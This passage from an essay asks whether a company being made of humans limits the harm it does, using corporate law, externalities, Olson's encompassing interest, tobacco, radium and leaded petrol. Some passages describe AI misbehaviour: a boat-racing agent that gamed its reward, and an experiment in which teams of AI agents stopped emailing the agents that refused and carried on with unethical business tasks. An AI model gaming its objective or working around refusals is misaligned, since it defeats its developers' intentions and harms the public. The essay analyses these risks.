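# Shared human fate as a limit on harmful companies, and what AI staff would change

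## Companies, the people inside them and the comparison with AI

A company is an organisation that the law treats as a person in its own right. Investors own it, managers run it and staff do its work, usually to make a profit. Several writers have compared companies with AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests, since a company can also pursue its goal at other people's expense. Unlike an AI system, though, a company is made up of humans, so a harm that reached everyone on Earth would reach them too. It is an open question how much this restrains companies, and what would happen to the restraint if AI systems did the work. Both answers depend on who the people in a company are and what each of them can decide.

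### Owners, directors and managers

Because a company is a legal person, it can own a building, borrow money, sign contracts and go to court under its own name, and it carries on when its founders die. The Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 made companies easy to set up in Britain by creating a register to which people could add a company for a fee, as the science fiction writer Charlie Stross recounts in *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018). Companies now take much the same form across the world's market economies. *Foundations of Corporate Law* (Armour, Hansmann and colleagues, 2017) lists five features that almost all large firms share: legal personality, limited liability, shares that holders can sell, management under a board, and ownership by investors.

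Those investors are the shareholders. They own shares, but the company owns its own property, so a shareholder in an airline has no right to use its planes. By default, each share carries one vote and an equal slice of any profit the company pays out. Open Casebook, a free collection of law textbooks, describes how this works in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies. The shareholders elect a board of directors. The board formally manages the company, but mostly by appointing a chief executive and other senior managers, who make the day-to-day decisions. The board also decides whether to pay shareholders any of the year's profit or keep it in the business.

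The owner of a corner shop often manages it too, but large companies usually have separate owners and managers. A large company needs more money than a few people can supply, so it sells shares to thousands of investors, who are too many to run it together. Most of them wouldn't know how to run it, and many don't know that they are owners. A teacher with a pension, for example, may own a tiny part of several hundred companies through a fund and be unable to name ten of them. Investors can also sell their shares at any time, so the owners change every trading day, and the company needs managers who stay.

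The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means made this separation of ownership from control famous in 1932 with *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, which described the big American companies of their day. According to the summary of the book in Dissent's *The Corporation in America*, stockholders were effectively passive, and their only real power was to sell. Managers had some reason to fear losing shareholders' confidence, but that fear constrained them only weakly. Later historians have questioned how general the pattern was. *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, a survey of that research in the *Business History Review*, acknowledges that American companies vary a good deal but concludes that the separation is still the right reference point for them. In other countries, and in some American companies, one large shareholder may hold real control.

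When someone argues that the humans in a company would never allow something terrible, it is fair to ask which humans they mean. Most shareholders will learn of the decision only from the news. The manager who makes it may own very little of the company, and the employee who carries it out may own none.

Limited liability caps what shareholders can lose through a company's debts. If an investor buys £1,000 of shares in a company that later collapses with debts of £50 million, the investor loses only the £1,000. In an ordinary partnership, each general partner is liable for the firm's debts, and creditors can pursue the partner's savings and house. Limited liability is a large part of why strangers are willing to fund businesses that they don't supervise. It also means that when a company's losses are large enough, part of them falls on lenders, who agreed to the risk, and sometimes on people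 whom the company has injured, who did not. The cap doesn't protect shareholders from polluted air, or managers from prosecution for crimes they personally committed.

### Profit, and costs that fall on other people

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) counts something as an agent whenever describing it as pursuing a goal helps us predict what it will do. This loose definition is good enough for most purposes. If a pedestrian is walking straight towards a crossing, we can infer that they probably want to cross without studying their leg movements. Similarly, describing a business as making a product in order to earn profits helps us predict a lot of what it does.

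Profit gets this central place partly because any company, whether it sells beer, electric cars or life insurance, has to bring in money or it will go bust or a rival will buy it. Stross therefore calls making money an instrumental goal, meaning one that serves whatever other goals the company has. Describing companies this way is still a simplification, because the people who work for them also want other things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, points out in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that an executive may pass up a gain for the company out of fear of personal legal trouble, or because of other concerns in the executive's own life.

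The trouble with profit as a goal is that it leaves out harm to other people. Take a bakery that delivers its bread at five every morning in an old diesel van. A clean, quiet van would cost the baker €200 a month more. Suppose the old van passes forty households, and its noise and fumes are bad enough that each household would pay €10 a month to be rid of them. The street then loses €400 a month so that the bakery can save €200. The baker need not be a bad person for this to go on, because only the €200 appears in the bakery's accounts.

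Economists call the €400 an externality: a cost of a company's activity that falls on people who have no part in the decision and receive no payment for it. In principle the neighbours could club together and pay the baker €250 to change vans, and everyone would come out ahead. In practice they would have to find each other, agree on who pays what, and deal with the household that claims not to mind the noise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, connect this kind of failure to a basic theorem of economics. If markets were perfectly competitive and people could trade everything, including effects on third parties, then voluntary trade would lead to a state in which nobody could gain without somebody else losing. An externality is a case where one of those trades is missing. (Even the ideal market would not treat people equally, they add. It gives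 little weight to anyone who starts with little to trade.)

Governments can fill the gap with rules or taxes. A charge of €400 a month on an old van, equal to the harm it causes, would make the new van cheaper for the baker. Carbon taxes apply the same idea to the fossil fuel industry. In an interview with the NZ Herald, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described that industry as a machine with human components and a bad objective.

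Stross cites the World Health Organization's figure of about one and a quarter million deaths a year in car accidents, and treats them as side effects of the effort to sell cars. This is too simple, because drivers choose to drive and get something in return for the risk, so their deaths shouldn't be counted in the same way as the death of a child on the pavement. But some of the deaths are externalities in the strict sense, and Stross is right that seat belts and crumple zones are due in good part to regulation.

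### What "misaligned" means

The word *misaligned* comes up mostly in discussions of AI. Alignment is commonly understood, according to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), as the problem of ensuring that AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions or values. A misaligned system tends to behave otherwise. The standard small example is a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted it to win races, but they rewarded it for points. A boat could collect more points by circling a cluster of targets, so the system did that and never finished the course.

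Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think programming mistakes of this kind are largely unavoidable, for a reason drawn from the study of contracts between people. A promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks like a complete contract, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. Nobody can write down every contingency, and much of what people care about is hard to describe or check. A designer faces the same problems when choosing a score for an AI system to maximise.

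Economists studied misalignment for decades before AI researchers did. They call the person who hands over a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent, and they study how far the agent's interests can differ from the principal's. Shareholders and managers are a textbook example, and the gap that Berle and Means described is a misalignment in this sense.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment as a propensity for behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Those parties often disagree, and a system can satisfy one of them by harming another. Korinek and Balwit therefore distinguish *direct alignment*, which means that a system pursues the goals of whoever operates it, from *social alignment*, which means that its goals fit those of society, counting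 everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a developer tries to keep racial bias out of a hiring tool, but the tool is biased anyway, which is a failure of direct alignment. In another, the operator of a social network builds a system to increase the time that people spend on it. The system succeeds, political polarisation rises sharply, and he leaves it running. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system does what its operator wants but harms the rest of society.

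Companies can go wrong in both ways, and fixing one problem may worsen the other. A manager who spends the shareholders' money on a private jet is failing the owners, while one who serves them faithfully will keep the old diesel van on the road for as long as it is cheaper. Writers on AI who call a company misaligned nearly always mean the second problem. In this sense, a *misaligned company* is one whose pursuit of its own goals, usually profit, works against the interests of people in general. The definition is imprecise because people disagree about their interests. Misalignment is also a matter of degree, and the bakery is a very mild case.

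In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) was already applying the language of alignment to companies. He found it ironic that people hoped to give AI systems friendly goals when society had done nothing to ensure that Facebook's and Amazon's goals were "aligned with the public good". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends the term to the economy as a whole, and argues that AI will not end up aligned with human wellbeing if the economy that produces it isn't.

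### Companies as slow AI

The comparison between companies and AI is older than the vocabulary now used for it. In the 1950s, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener counted corporations, armies and government bureaus among the "machines of flesh and blood" to which people hand over their decisions. Stross and Chiang gave the idea its present form within weeks of each other. In a talk in December 2017, Stross called companies "very old, very slow AIs", and Chiang likened them to the runaway AI of doomsday stories, which never evaluates whether its course is a good idea. Yudkowsky and Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, have each found that the comparison holds only in some respects.

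Chiang then suggested that fears of superintelligent AI reflect Silicon Valley more than they reflect AI. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a real likeness between two things is no evidence that one of them is harmless. But he accepted the likeness. He wrote that Facebook "knows" that people value friendships away from the screen, since it consists entirely of humans who know it, but that it has no incentive to act on the knowledge.

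If that is right, having humans inside does not by itself make a company humane. Companies have done great harm with ordinary people on the payroll, yet none has tried to end humanity. There may be mundane explanations, such as a lack of means, but one proposed reason is that companies consist of humans. In Yudkowsky's example on Arbital, even a tobacco company employs only people who might balk at being turned into paperclips. The *shared-fate limit* is the supposed limit on a company's harm that comes from its owners, managers and staff being human. Does it exist in today's companies, how strong is it, and how much of it would remain if AI replaced the staff, then the managers, and then the owners?

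## What exactly is supposed to limit a harmful company

Yudkowsky accepts on Arbital that some companies, including tobacco companies, have at times acted like psychopaths towards the outside world. He contrasts them with the *paperclip maximiser*, a well-known thought experiment about an AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A powerful enough version of the system would kill everyone to make paperclips from the atoms in their bodies. Unlike a tobacco company, it contains nobody who would object to becoming paperclips.

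He can imagine a board of directors that "might wedge itself into pressing a button" that would turn everything, including the directors, into paperclips. He claims only that most companies, most of the time, don't act in unison against the personal interests of all their executives, directors, employees and shareholders. People notice which risks they would bear personally. If a company assassinated a rival's chief executive, for example, much of the gain would go to other people in the company, while the few who arranged the killing would face prison.

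History is a weak test of this claim. Arbital lists ten ways a paperclip maximiser might differ from a company. Nearly all concern ability, such as thinking much faster, copying itself, or inventing tactics no human has imagined, and only the last concerns its goals. No company has had such abilities, so humanity's survival so far is little evidence that the people inside companies limit the harm they do.

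### Stake, dependence, refusal and concern

A company of humans might stop short of causing harm for several reasons. Suppose a chemical company can make a cheap solvent whose vapour will make the air unbreathable everywhere within ten years. The finance director opposes it because she would suffocate. This is her *stake*, meaning what she personally stands to lose if the harm occurs. The sales manager points out that the solvent would kill the company's customers. This is an example of the company's *dependence*, meaning its need for living workers, customers and a functioning state in order to operate. An engineer won't start up the plant, and rings a newspaper. This is *refusal*, which covers both declining to carry out an instruction and exposing it.

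A chemist at the same company has a terminal illness and will die long before the air goes bad. She still opposes the solvent out of *concern* for the other people it would kill. Concern is easy to confuse with stake because most people who would die in a disaster also care about the other victims.

Stake and concern are motives, while refusal is an action that people with either motive can take. A motive is useless without the power to act on it. A clerk in the accounts department may dread suffocation as much as the finance director does, but never hear about the solvent. Dependence is a fact about the company, whether or not anyone thinks about it. On its own, it stops the company only after the customers are gone, which is too late in the solvent case. It can prevent the harm only if somebody foresees the collapse and cares about it.

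Strictly speaking, only people's stake in the outcome has to do with sharing a fate. Someone who says that humans would never let a company destroy the world may be relying on human decency instead.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler bears on how much people still care about an outcome once they have no personal stake in it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife*, he starts from the idea that we all tacitly assume human life will continue long after our own deaths. He asks how we would feel if we knew that an asteroid would destroy the Earth after we had died naturally. Most of us would be appalled, but perhaps only because we would be thinking of our children and grandchildren. He therefore offers a second story, recounted in the New Statesman, in which humanity becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but the species comes to an end.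 Scheffler expects that we would still be deeply troubled. According to the London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike*, he thinks that humanity's having a future matters more to us than our own continued existence.

If he is even partly right, people will care about some harms that can't affect them or their families. But this is a conjecture about how people would feel, and it is easier to feel troubled about the end of humanity than to give up a promotion to prevent it.

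### The argument from stake, step by step

Of the four, stake is the one that seems to need the least faith in human nature. The argument needs five premises:

1. The harm reaches the people who decide.
2. They foresee it.
3. They can prevent it by their own choice.
4. They value avoiding it above what they would gain by going ahead.
5. Their wishes govern what the company does.

If all five premises hold, the company will not cause the harm. If one fails, stake no longer rules out the harm, though concern or the law might still prevent it. If each premise held independently nine times in ten, all five would hold only 59% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because real premises are not independent. For example, a harm that is easy to foresee is often easier to prevent as well.

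The first premise already fails for many harms. A director of a cigarette company can avoid most of the danger of cigarettes by not smoking. Other directors may have *insulation* from a harm, meaning they can avoid it through distance, money, delay or legal structure. Most of these defences would not work against the solvent, but an eighty-year-old director might reasonably expect to die before the air turned bad.

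The second premise can fail even for an expert who is exposed to the danger himself. Sabin von Sochocky was a doctor who had studied radioactivity with the Curies in Paris. In 1913 he invented a luminous paint containing radium, and the next year he co-founded a company to exploit it. Its New Jersey factory employed young women to paint watch dials. *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (Coursey, 2022) describes how von Sochocky supervised the extraction of the radium and became badly contaminated. Whenever he used an electroscope, an instrument for measuring radiation, he had to correct the reading for his own radioactivity. In 1920 the company set up a separate laboratory, three-quarters of a mile from the plant, to keep stray radiation away from its instruments.

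Von Sochocky had as large a stake as anyone could have, and he had a measurement of it. Yet he grasped the nature of the dial painters' disease only in February 1925, four years after the company's treasurer had pushed him out as president. That same year Harrison Martland, who carried out autopsies on several of the workers, found that von Sochocky was radioactive too. Von Sochocky died in 1928. Scientists already knew that large amounts of radium outside the body caused burns. The danger of swallowing tiny amounts was less obvious, and as Coursey recounts, company managers at first denied it, with help from academic scientists, doctors and public health officials. The second premise can fail through ignorance or denial, and a large stake may encourage denial, because people don't want to believe that they have poisoned themselves.

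The third premise is that other companies won't sell the harmful product if this one refuses. Suppose twenty companies can make the solvent. If our finance director blocks it at hers, the other nineteen will sell it, and she will get a smaller bonus and suffocate anyway. She has as much at stake as before, but that now gives her little reason to block it.

Money can also outweigh a director's stake in avoiding a disaster. Suppose a director would accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of death for £10,000 or more. If a project carries that risk and pays him a £50,000 bonus, his stake won't hold him back. This is true whether the accident would kill only him or everyone on Earth, because stake counts only what he loses himself. Concern for others changes the calculation enormously, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to eight million deaths. If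 we expect directors to be more careful with all of humanity than with their own lives, we are expecting concern from them.

Yudkowsky's concession about the board puts the fifth premise in doubt. *The Abilene Paradox* (Harvey, 1974) uses a family trip to illustrate how people can get stuck in something that none of them wants. On a July afternoon in Texas, at 104 degrees Fahrenheit, Harvey's father-in-law suggested driving 53 miles to a cafeteria in Abilene, in a car without air conditioning. They all agreed to go and were miserable. When they got home, they discovered that none of the four had wanted to go. The father-in-law had suggested it only because he thought the others might be bored.

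Harvey, a professor of management, saw the same thing happen in organisations. At a company he calls Ozyx, a consultant spoke privately with the president, the vice-president for research and the research manager about an expensive project. Each said that the project would fail and that the cost of continuing it endangered the whole company. None had told the others. The vice-president thought he would probably lose his job if he questioned the project, and the president worried about bad press and the vice-president's ulcer. At the next budget meeting they praised the project and voted unanimously to fund it for another year. The company later missed a payroll and had two years of cutbacks.

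This is about as close as an ordinary company comes to pressing Yudkowsky's button. The three men had a stake, saw the danger and could have stopped it together, but the company went ahead. Harvey says organisations do this frequently, but he gives examples rather than a count, and his executives were risking their jobs, not their lives. I expect most people would speak up sooner if their own lives were at risk, though staying quiet might be easier if that risk were distant or disputed.

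A company can also do harm without anyone deciding to. Suppose a biscuit maker tests small changes to its recipes every month and keeps whichever version sells best. After five years the biscuits contain far more sugar. The wishes of the people in the company had little effect on the result, because nobody ever had to choose it.

### How much harm fits under the ceiling

Even if all five premises hold, they rule out only harms that reach the people in charge. Shared fate therefore limits how bad the worst outcomes can be, but it does little to restrain a company in its ordinary business.

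Tobacco shows how much harm companies can do despite the limit of shared human fate. According to WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026), tobacco kills more than seven million people a year, including over 1.6 million non-smokers who breathe other people's smoke. St Claire, Fayokun and colleagues (2020) write in *The World Health Organization's World No Tobacco Day 2020 Campaign* that the product kills half of its users. The industry has done this for decades with human owners, managers and staff.

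Cigarette companies need living smokers, but not the same ones every year, so depending on customers doesn't necessarily stop a company from harming them. In a 1984 document quoted by St Claire and colleagues, the American cigarette company R.J. Reynolds described younger adults as "the only source of replacement smokers". Coughlin and Janecek (1998), in *A Review of R.J. Reynolds' Internal Documents Produced in Mangini*, trace the same reasoning through the company's files. In 1974 its marketing chief told the parent company's board that people aged 14 to 24 represented "tomorrow's cigarette business". An internal report from 1980 compared the roughly one million smokers who had turned 18 the year before with the 450,000 or so aged over fifty who had left the market. Coughlin and Janecek represented the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the company, so their commentary is hostile, but the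 figures and quotations come from the company's own documents.

In that lawsuit, a San Francisco lawyer named Janet Mangini said the company's advertisements featuring the cartoon character Joe Camel were aimed at children. The company dropped the campaign in 1997 as part of a settlement and acknowledged that the case had contributed to the decision. The restraint came from Mangini, the courts, and the cities and counties that joined her, not from the executives' need for breathable air.

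Being made up of humans doesn't stop a company from doing great harm, as the companies that shipped enslaved Africans across the Atlantic show. If the only limit were that a company's people must live with the harm it does, the company could kill everyone on Earth except them and anyone they couldn't do without. Its dependence on customers and workers would stop it somewhat earlier, when too few of them remained. To protect strangers the company doesn't need, somebody has to care about them or have the power to punish the company.

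### Three imaginary companies

It is easier to see which factor limits the company if we remove some of them. In the solvent example, suppose first that everyone who owns, manages or works for the company has a year to live and no children, while the air will last for ten years. Nobody there has a personal stake any more. The company will still lose all its customers eventually, but nobody there will live to see it. The staff can still refuse to make the solvent, and Scheffler's argument suggests that many of them would want to. Anyone who is confident that the staff would refuse is relying on the staff's concern for others. A milder version of this case occurs in real companies whenever people in their sixties make decisions whose effects will arrive in a hundred years.

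If everyone in the company instead had a long life in a sealed habitat with its own air, water and food, they would again lose their stake, this time because of where they live. If they still sold solvent to people outside, the company would depend on those customers and have a commercial reason to keep them alive. That reason would disappear if the habitat could supply everything the staff wanted. Their concern for people outside might be weaker than that of the dying staff, who at least spend their last year among the people they would be killing, or stronger, because they would have to live with what they did. Both guesses are plausible, and neither involves a shared fate.

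In the third company, AI agents do the work of the employees and managers, and their developer has trained them to care about people. The agents don't breathe, so they have no personal stake in whether the company makes the solvent, though its human owners still do. The company also still needs customers, and probably people to run the power stations. It is hard to know whether the training makes the agents feel concern as the dying chemist does, but for this purpose they only need to reliably decline to make the solvent. If they do, the company could be safer than one full of frightened humans, because the agents would also object to harms that spare the people in charge.

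An experiment suggests that training each agent well may not be enough. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same business tasks to single AI agents and to teams of agents built on the same model. Ten of the twelve tasks drew on cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. In the main test, which used a 2025 version of Anthropic's Claude, the teams met the business goals better than the single agents but followed Anthropic's published ethical rules for the model less closely. When some agents on a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on.

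Refusals explain only part of the difference. On a seven-point ethics scale, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams, and about 78% of that gap remained after Shen and colleagues removed every case of refusal. They think agents with a narrow piece of the job lose sight of the ethical rules that apply to the whole. The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, don't claim that every model behaves this way. Still, the fifth premise fails here too, in a company without any humans. Unlike Harvey's executives, these agents sometimes voiced their objections, but their team worked around them.

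### The most general version of the claim

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the idea from companies to economies, cultures and states. They argue that these systems serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need human labour and thought to run. They acknowledge that such systems have still committed horrors, including genocide. But every system that did so relied on humans, which left people some influence and meant that a system that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. They argue that even this limit may no longer hold if AI gradually takes over the human roles.

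The argument applies to ideas and governments as well as companies. An ideology that killed off its believers would run out of people to spread it, so even the worst ideologies could do only so much damage. A dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders or stand aside during a coup. An ideology spread by AI systems, or a police force made up of them, would escape those limits.

This argument rests mostly on dependence and partly on refusal. It has an advantage over the argument from stake, because it doesn't require anyone to foresee the harm or be in a position to stop it. A system that starves the people it depends on will weaken even if its leaders are ignorant, reckless or sheltered from the harm.

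The weak point is the word "eventually". The famine in China between 1959 and 1961 killed tens of millions of people, and the Communist Party, whose policies did much to cause it, still governs the country. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly reply that the party changed course, as a government that needs its people must sooner or later. But that makes the limit much looser than "collapse" suggests, because a system can apparently fail a great many people for several years and survive by correcting itself.

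Dependence also works best on harms that build up slowly or happen in one place at a time. In Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture, harmful customs tend to die out because the communities that hold them lose to other communities, which requires that some communities escape the harm. A company that poisons its own town may go bankrupt, and its competitors can learn from the example, but nobody would be left to learn from the solvent or Yudkowsky's button. Protection from a single irreversible disaster has to come from people who see it coming and can stop it, so it again depends on stake, concern and refusal.

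Kulveit and colleagues write that it is hard to appreciate how much societies' reliance on people has protected us, because we have never seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody can yet measure the protection directly. The available evidence comes from partial cases, where some people in a company escaped the harm or stood to gain enough to accept it.

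## Why a harm shared by everyone restrains a single firm so little

Even if a manager foresees a harm that nobody can escape, her own stake in avoiding it might not restrain her. Her refusal might not prevent the harm, and even if it would, she might gain more by going ahead than she would lose.

Sharing a harm can do little to change a decision-maker's choice, as the baker with the old diesel van shows. Suppose he moves into a flat on the street, where he minds the noise and fumes as much as each of the forty households does. He values the comfort he loses at €10 a month, but keeping the van still saves him €200, so he keeps it.

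In general, a self-interested person goes ahead when the private gain is larger than his or her share of the added loss:

*g* > *s* × *L*

Here *g* is the gain to the person deciding, *L* is the total loss that the decision adds for everyone, and *s* is the fraction of that loss that the person deciding bears. For the baker, *L* is €410 and *s* is one forty-first. If ten thousand households could hear the van instead of forty, *L* would rise to about €100,000 a month, but *s* would shrink in proportion and the baker would still lose €10. If he is selfish, the number of other victims makes no difference to him. He cares only about the harm to his own home, which is one reason to look at pollution near the houses of executives.

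### A small chance of killing everyone

The same condition covers harms that kill people, if we put a dollar value on a life. Suppose a manager will earn $1 million by approving a project that adds one percentage point to the risk of human extinction, and that she values avoiding certain death at $10 million. Her own expected loss is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, so she comes out $900,000 ahead. About eight billion people are alive, so the expected number of deaths is 80 million, roughly the toll of the Second World War. She would still come out ahead if the project added nine percentage points.

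Valuing the manager's life at $10 million is a simplification. Economists infer figures of this size from the extra pay that people want for slightly dangerous work. If ten thousand workers each accept $1,000 for a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death, they collect $10 million in total for one expected death. Hardly anyone would accept certain death for $10 million, and many people would want far more than $100,000 to accept a 1% chance of dying, though some take such gambles for very little. But the manager would have to value her life at ten times as much, $100 million, before the project stopped being worth it to her.

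Even slight concern for other people would reverse the result. Her $900,000 profit, divided by 80 million expected deaths, is just over one cent per death. If she would give up even two cents to save each of those people, she would refuse. Nearly everyone cares about strangers more than that, but people seldom multiply that concern by the number of lives at stake. Someone who would ruin an expensive suit to pull one child out of a pond doesn't feel 80 million times as strongly about 80 million people, particularly when the danger is a one-in-a-hundred possibility described deep in a risk assessment.

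In realistic conditions, her personal loss is even smaller. If she is sixty and the disaster is thirty years away, she may have a one-in-four chance of living to see it, which cuts the $100,000 to $25,000. If she also discounts the future by 3% a year, as an investor might, her loss falls to about $10,000. The delay does not reduce the harm to people who will be alive at the time.

Doubt about the cause has a similar effect. If she thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the scientists warning about the project are right, she divides her expected loss by five. It is reasonable to give a less likely harm less weight. But the expected death toll is still 16 million, and with a million dollars at stake, she has a motive to find the scientists unconvincing.

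Finally, suppose another company is 90% likely to carry out the same project if hers doesn't. Her company's refusal would then stop the project in only one case in ten, so going ahead costs her a tenth as much as before. Together, the delay, the doubt and the rival reduce her personal stake in the decision to about $200.

### When managers would want a law against themselves

If twenty companies each go ahead with a project that adds its own 1% risk, the combined risk is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). Each manager gains $1 million and loses an expected $1.8 million, so they would all be better off if they all refused. But whatever the others do, each manager is better off approving her own project. This is the *free-rider problem*, in which each party gains by adding to a shared harm because it bears only a small part of the total.

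Managers in this position could sensibly lobby for a law against their own projects. With only ten companies, though, they would have no selfish reason to want one. The combined risk would be 9.6%, which costs each manager $960,000, so they would all rather have the million.

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson illustrates the free-rider problem with public order. In a society of a million people, someone who helps to keep the peace bears the whole burden of that effort but gets only about a millionth of the benefit. Large populations therefore don't provide order by voluntary agreement, even though everyone would gain from it. Small groups often do, because in a hunter-gatherer band of 50 or 100 people, each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit and can make its own cooperation depend on what its neighbours do. An industry with five producers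 is more like the band, so its members might agree among themselves, though not necessarily on anything that benefits the public.

Olson's explanation for why most large societies have avoided anarchy came from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed the people in his territory heavily but used his army to suppress bandits, and most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits. A bandit who is passing through takes everything he can carry, but one who intends to tax the same farmers next year does better if he leaves them a reason to plant and stops others from robbing them. Olson calls this ruler's stake in the prosperity of the whole territory an *encompassing interest*.

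The size of that interest determines how much damage the ruler will do. Suppose he takes a third of the national income in tax. If he raises taxes further, he collects more of what people earn, but they work and invest less, and he loses a third of the income that disappears. He therefore gains from taking another dollar until doing so cuts the national income by three dollars, because his third of that loss equals the dollar he took. With a half share he would stop at two dollars. By Olson's reckoning, a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it has no selfish reason to stop until society loses at least a hundred dollars for each dollar it wins. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that a ruling majority whose members also earn money in the market will take less than an autocrat would. If they earn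 a large enough share of the country's income, they take nothing for themselves.

By the earlier condition, the decider stops when *L* reaches *g* divided by *s*. A manager whose only stake in humanity's survival is her own life has a share of one in eight billion. If we price everyone's life as she prices her own, her project costs humanity $800 trillion and gains her $1 million. That is $800 million of harm per dollar of gain, a tenth of the level at which she would stop under Olson's rule.

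Olson's ruler restrains himself only if he also expects to stay in power. An autocrat who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, and so becomes a roving bandit again. His subjects therefore have good reason to want him to live long. A chief executive who plans to retire in three years has some of the same incentives, although Olson deliberately assumes that rulers are selfish, and many managers are less selfish than that.

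### Investors who own a piece of everything

If decision-makers do harm because they bear too little of it, someone who bears more might restrain them. Large investors seem promising, since many of them own shares in nearly every listed company. Hansen and Lott (1996), in *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers*, argue that such shareholders want each company to maximise the value of their whole portfolio rather than its own value, which means taking account of the harm that companies do to one another.

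Suppose a chemical plant saves $1 million by dumping waste that costs a fish farm downstream $3 million. An investor who owns 1% of the plant and nothing else gains $10,000 from the dumping. An investor who owns 1% of both gains $10,000 but loses $30,000, so they want the dumping to stop. Later writers call investors who hold a slice of the whole market *universal owners*. They have applied the idea mostly to climate change, because a pension fund that owns part of an oil company also owns part of the insurers, farms and seaside hotels that a hotter climate would damage. The legal scholar Madison Condon made this case in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020).

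A universal owner bears the whole cost only of harms that are reflected in share prices. The argument works for the fish farm because the victim is a company with shares. If the waste gave children asthma instead, the portfolio's value would hardly change. *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation* (Magill, Quinzii and Rochet, 2015) describes a similar gap for the risks that large firms impose on their workers and consumers. Shareholders don't bear those risks, so firms invest too little in preventing them.

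Savers also seldom vote the shares their money buys, because the fund company does it for them. Suppose the company charges them 0.05% a year, a plausible fee for an index fund. If a polluter reduces the value of the fund's holdings by $1 billion, the savers lose the billion and the fund company loses $500,000 a year in fees. The company may easily spend more than that on a fight with the polluter's board, and each saver owns too little to take up the fight alone. Another legal scholar, Roberto Tallarita, adds in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) that many polluters lie outside these portfolios. He also argues that directors who sacrificed their own company's profits to benefit other companies would be failing any shareholder who didn't own the others.

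Big funds do sometimes act. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small hedge fund that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the oil company's board with support from some of the largest index fund managers. However, Engine No. 1 argued largely that Exxon's strategy was bad for Exxon's own shareholders, so its victory is only weak evidence that universal owners will make one company give up profit for the good of the others they own.

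Takeovers may undo what decent owners achieve. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies should maximize shareholder welfare not market value*, describe a company choosing between a clean option and a dirtier, more profitable one. Shareholders who care about the damage may vote for the clean option if they feel responsible for the result. But a bidder who plans to run the company dirty can afford to offer more for the shares than they are worth under the clean plan. A small shareholder knows that her few shares won't decide the bid, so she may as well take the money. The free-rider problem thus recurs even among well-meaning shareholders, and Hart and Zingales call the result an "amoral drift".

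Owning shares in every company gives an investor little extra reason to prevent extinction. An investor with a $500,000 pension spread across the world's companies would lose the pension along with her life. If she values her life at $10 million, diversification raises her stake in preventing extinction by 5%.

### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is a good test of the condition, because the harm reached nearly everyone and a few companies could have prevented it. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead would stop a car engine from knocking, which happens when fuel burns too early and wastes power. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In March 1922 Pierre du Pont, then president of General Motors, told his brother Irénée that the additive was "very poisonous if absorbed through the skin" (The Nation, 2000). Irénée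 was chairman of DuPont, the chemical company that would manufacture the additive.

That autumn an official at the US Public Health Service estimated that each gallon burned would emit four grams of lead oxide, and he worried that the lead would build up along busy roads. When the surgeon general asked about the danger, Midgley replied that the question had received "very serious consideration", although nobody had collected experimental data.

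In January 1923 Midgley cancelled several speeches because lead had affected his lungs, and he left for Florida for fresh air. In March he wrote to his boss from there that he thought they could count on at least 20% of American petrol sales, at three cents a gallon. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, puts this at about $36 million a year. In April General Motors set up a company to make the additive, with Midgley as vice-president.

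Seven workers had died at plants in Ohio and New Jersey by the autumn of 1924, and then five more died within a week at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey, some of them in straitjackets. Midgley washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters and blamed the workers for not following instructions. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol. In April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens", according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*.

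He was right. A committee of medical experts reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban, but it had studied few people for a short time. It warned that wider use might prove more dangerous and wanted the research to continue. According to Kovarik, the industry paid for most of that research for the next forty years, under the medical director of the company that sold the additive.

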